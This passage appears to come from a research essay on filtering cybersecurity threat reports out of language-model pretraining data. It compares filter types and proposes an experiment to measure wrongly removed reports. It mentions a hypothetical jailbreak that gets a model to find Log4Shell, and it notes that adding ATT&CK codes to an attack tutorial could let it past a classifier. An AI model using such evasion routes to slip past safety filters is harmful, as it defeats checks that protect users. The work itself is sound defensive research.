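The rule with the lowest rate is also the easiest to apply, because a reviewer can look for a working command without estimating its danger. But it treats a decades-old Windows command like a new exploit. The rule in the last row is closer to the ideal filter Rathi and Radford describe, which removes exactly the text that improves dangerous capabilities. They note that classifiers instead recognise text related to a subject, and that some text may improve a capability without obviously belonging to that subject.

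The danger of a detail also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the hypothetical example of a user who tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then but would not matter now, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a report that was risky when published might be harmless by the time a developer trains on it, especially if the affected organisations have installed the fix.

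There is a reasonable argument for removing even reports that look harmless individually. Each may add little, but a model trained on all of them could combine steps from several and adapt them to a new target. Linder and colleagues raise this concern about requests, where many small contributions can add up to an attack. A developer who removed reports for this reason would need to show that the whole collection improves the model's attack skills, which nobody has tested.

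A harmless document that a filter removes deliberately can still count as a false positive. Anthropic describes blocks on benign cyber requests as likely false positives even when they result from its safety margin. Filter builders could do the same and report any harmless documents they chose to remove. Since reasonable developers will disagree about detailed reports, they should publish the rate under at least the first two definitions in the table and state how many reports count as false positives under only one of them.

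The decision also doesn't have to be the same for every user. Roland and colleagues add a small module to the network for each restricted subject and direct most of what the model learns about that subject into it. A developer could switch the cybersecurity module on for verified defenders and off for everyone else. Missing labels affected this method less than filtering. With half the data unlabelled, its models scored 60% on a measure where lower is better, compared with 85% for filtered models. Anthropic says it hasn't used the method in any Claude model and warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

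### The excerpt under three kinds of filter

The Copper Heron excerpt shows that which documents get removed depends on the type of filter. A blocklist filter that removes any document containing two of the eleven attack terms in the competition study would keep the excerpt but remove the version that says "payload" and "C2 server".

A longer list would probably depend less on the author's style but would cover more ordinary security writing. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of 795 terms for measuring how much training data concerns cybersecurity. It includes "authentication", "encryption" and "vulnerability", so a filter based on it would target the whole subject. The researchers excluded 17 terms whose other meanings caused many false positives. They also found that the list missed text in other languages, so a filter based on it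 could remove the Copper Heron report in English but keep a Japanese translation.

How a developer chooses filter terms could protect threat reports from being filtered out. Suppose a cyber list follows the biology list's 40% rule for hazardous texts, and "payload" appears in 300 attack tutorials. If the harmless comparison texts are programming guides, and 100 of them contain the word, tutorials make up 75% of the texts containing it, so the word goes on the list. If the developer adds 600 threat reports that use the word to the comparison texts, the tutorials' share falls to 30% and the word stays off the list.

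A document classifier would give the whole excerpt one score. If the score were 0.2, a threshold of 0.0105 would remove the excerpt and a threshold of 0.5 would keep it. The score would depend mainly on the training examples. A classifier trained to separate attack tutorials from programming guides has not been trained to distinguish describing an attack from teaching one, and the excerpt resembles the tutorials more. Adding threat reports to the harmless examples should help, but the classifier might learn to treat ATT&CK codes as a sign that a document is harmless. It would then keep a real attack tutorial if someone had added the same codes to it.

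A passage-level filter could remove only the sentence with the deletion command and keep the other six. A more cautious setting might remove the four sentences on how Tallowbox arrived, survived a restart, deleted backups and ran its command. The model would then learn about false invoices, a domain and address that the group may soon abandon, and an alert rule without the description of the attack that explains it.

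Passage filters can also label too much text. Rathi and Radford used a rule to label neighbouring words, and a similar rule could extend the label from the excerpt's deletion command to nearby words about backups. The detection rule in the excerpt's last sentence also mentions deleting backup copies, so a filter trained on such labels might remove the advice along with the attack.

Labelling every word by hand would be expensive and may not be necessary. Rathi and Radford found that token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly less effective than those trained on word-level labels. A developer could therefore ask experts to label each sentence of a report instead of each word.

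### A test that could settle it

A decisive test would need about 1,000 real threat reports and a set of matched attack tutorials. Researchers could draw the reports from Malpedia's index and cap the number from each publisher so that one company's style doesn't dominate. They would match each report with a tutorial on the same ATT&CK technique, with a similar length and amount of code. Without this matching, a filter could score well just by recognising that reports are longer or have more headings. Rewriting some reports in the style of tutorials, and vice versa, would show whether a filter reacts to style or content.

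Several security experts should label each text independently, because Linder and colleagues found that experienced professionals sometimes disagree on these judgements. Without seeing the publisher's name, the experts could rate how much of an attack the text would carry out and how much it would help defenders. The researchers could also use these ratings to calculate the error rate under each definition.

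The researchers should then compare the filters at the same recall. Suppose filter A removes 60% of the tutorials and 10% of the reports, while filter B removes 95% and 35%. Filter A removes fewer reports only because it is set to remove less text overall. If the researchers adjust both thresholds until each filter removes 90% of the tutorials, A might remove 45% of the reports and B only 25%. With 1,000 independent reports, the margin of error on these rates would be about three percentage points.

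Researchers could use the same reports to test whether refusals predict filtering errors. They could ask several models to summarise each report more than once, with the external classifiers on and off, and record the refusals. If a filter removed 60% of the reports that models often refused and 10% of those they never refused, refusals would be a useful warning sign, even if the overall refusal and removal rates differed. If it removed 30% of each group, refusals would not help in choosing which reports to check.

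Counting removed reports still wouldn't show how much a model loses, so the last stage is to train models on equal amounts of text from three versions of a corpus: unfiltered, filtered, and filtered with the wrongly removed reports put back. The most important comparison is between the last two models. Researchers would test all three on defensive tasks, such as connecting an unfamiliar log entry with a known technique, and on attack tasks. The defensive questions shouldn't include the relevant report, because a filtered model can often use information that a user supplies.

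| When the reports return to the training data | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Defensive scores rise, attack scores don't | The filter removed useful text for no safety benefit |
| Both rise | Keeping the reports has a real cost, which the developer must weigh |
| Attack scores rise, defensive scores don't | Removing the reports was justified |
| Neither changes | Other documents cover the same facts, or the tests are too insensitive |

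The models would have to be fairly large, because Rathi and Radford found that models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to give useful results on their medical benchmarks. A well-funded research group could afford such an experiment. One training run for the 6.9-billion-parameter models in the biology project took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000.

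A version that uses less compute could train one model on the filtered corpus and change only the annealing data. In the biology project, annealing took about a tenth as many steps as the rest of pretraining. Roland and colleagues similarly added each specialist subject after the main training, and their models performed much like ones trained separately from the start. This approach would give the removed reports a larger share of the training text, which would make an effect easier to detect, but the measured effect would probably be larger than the loss from an ordinary filter.
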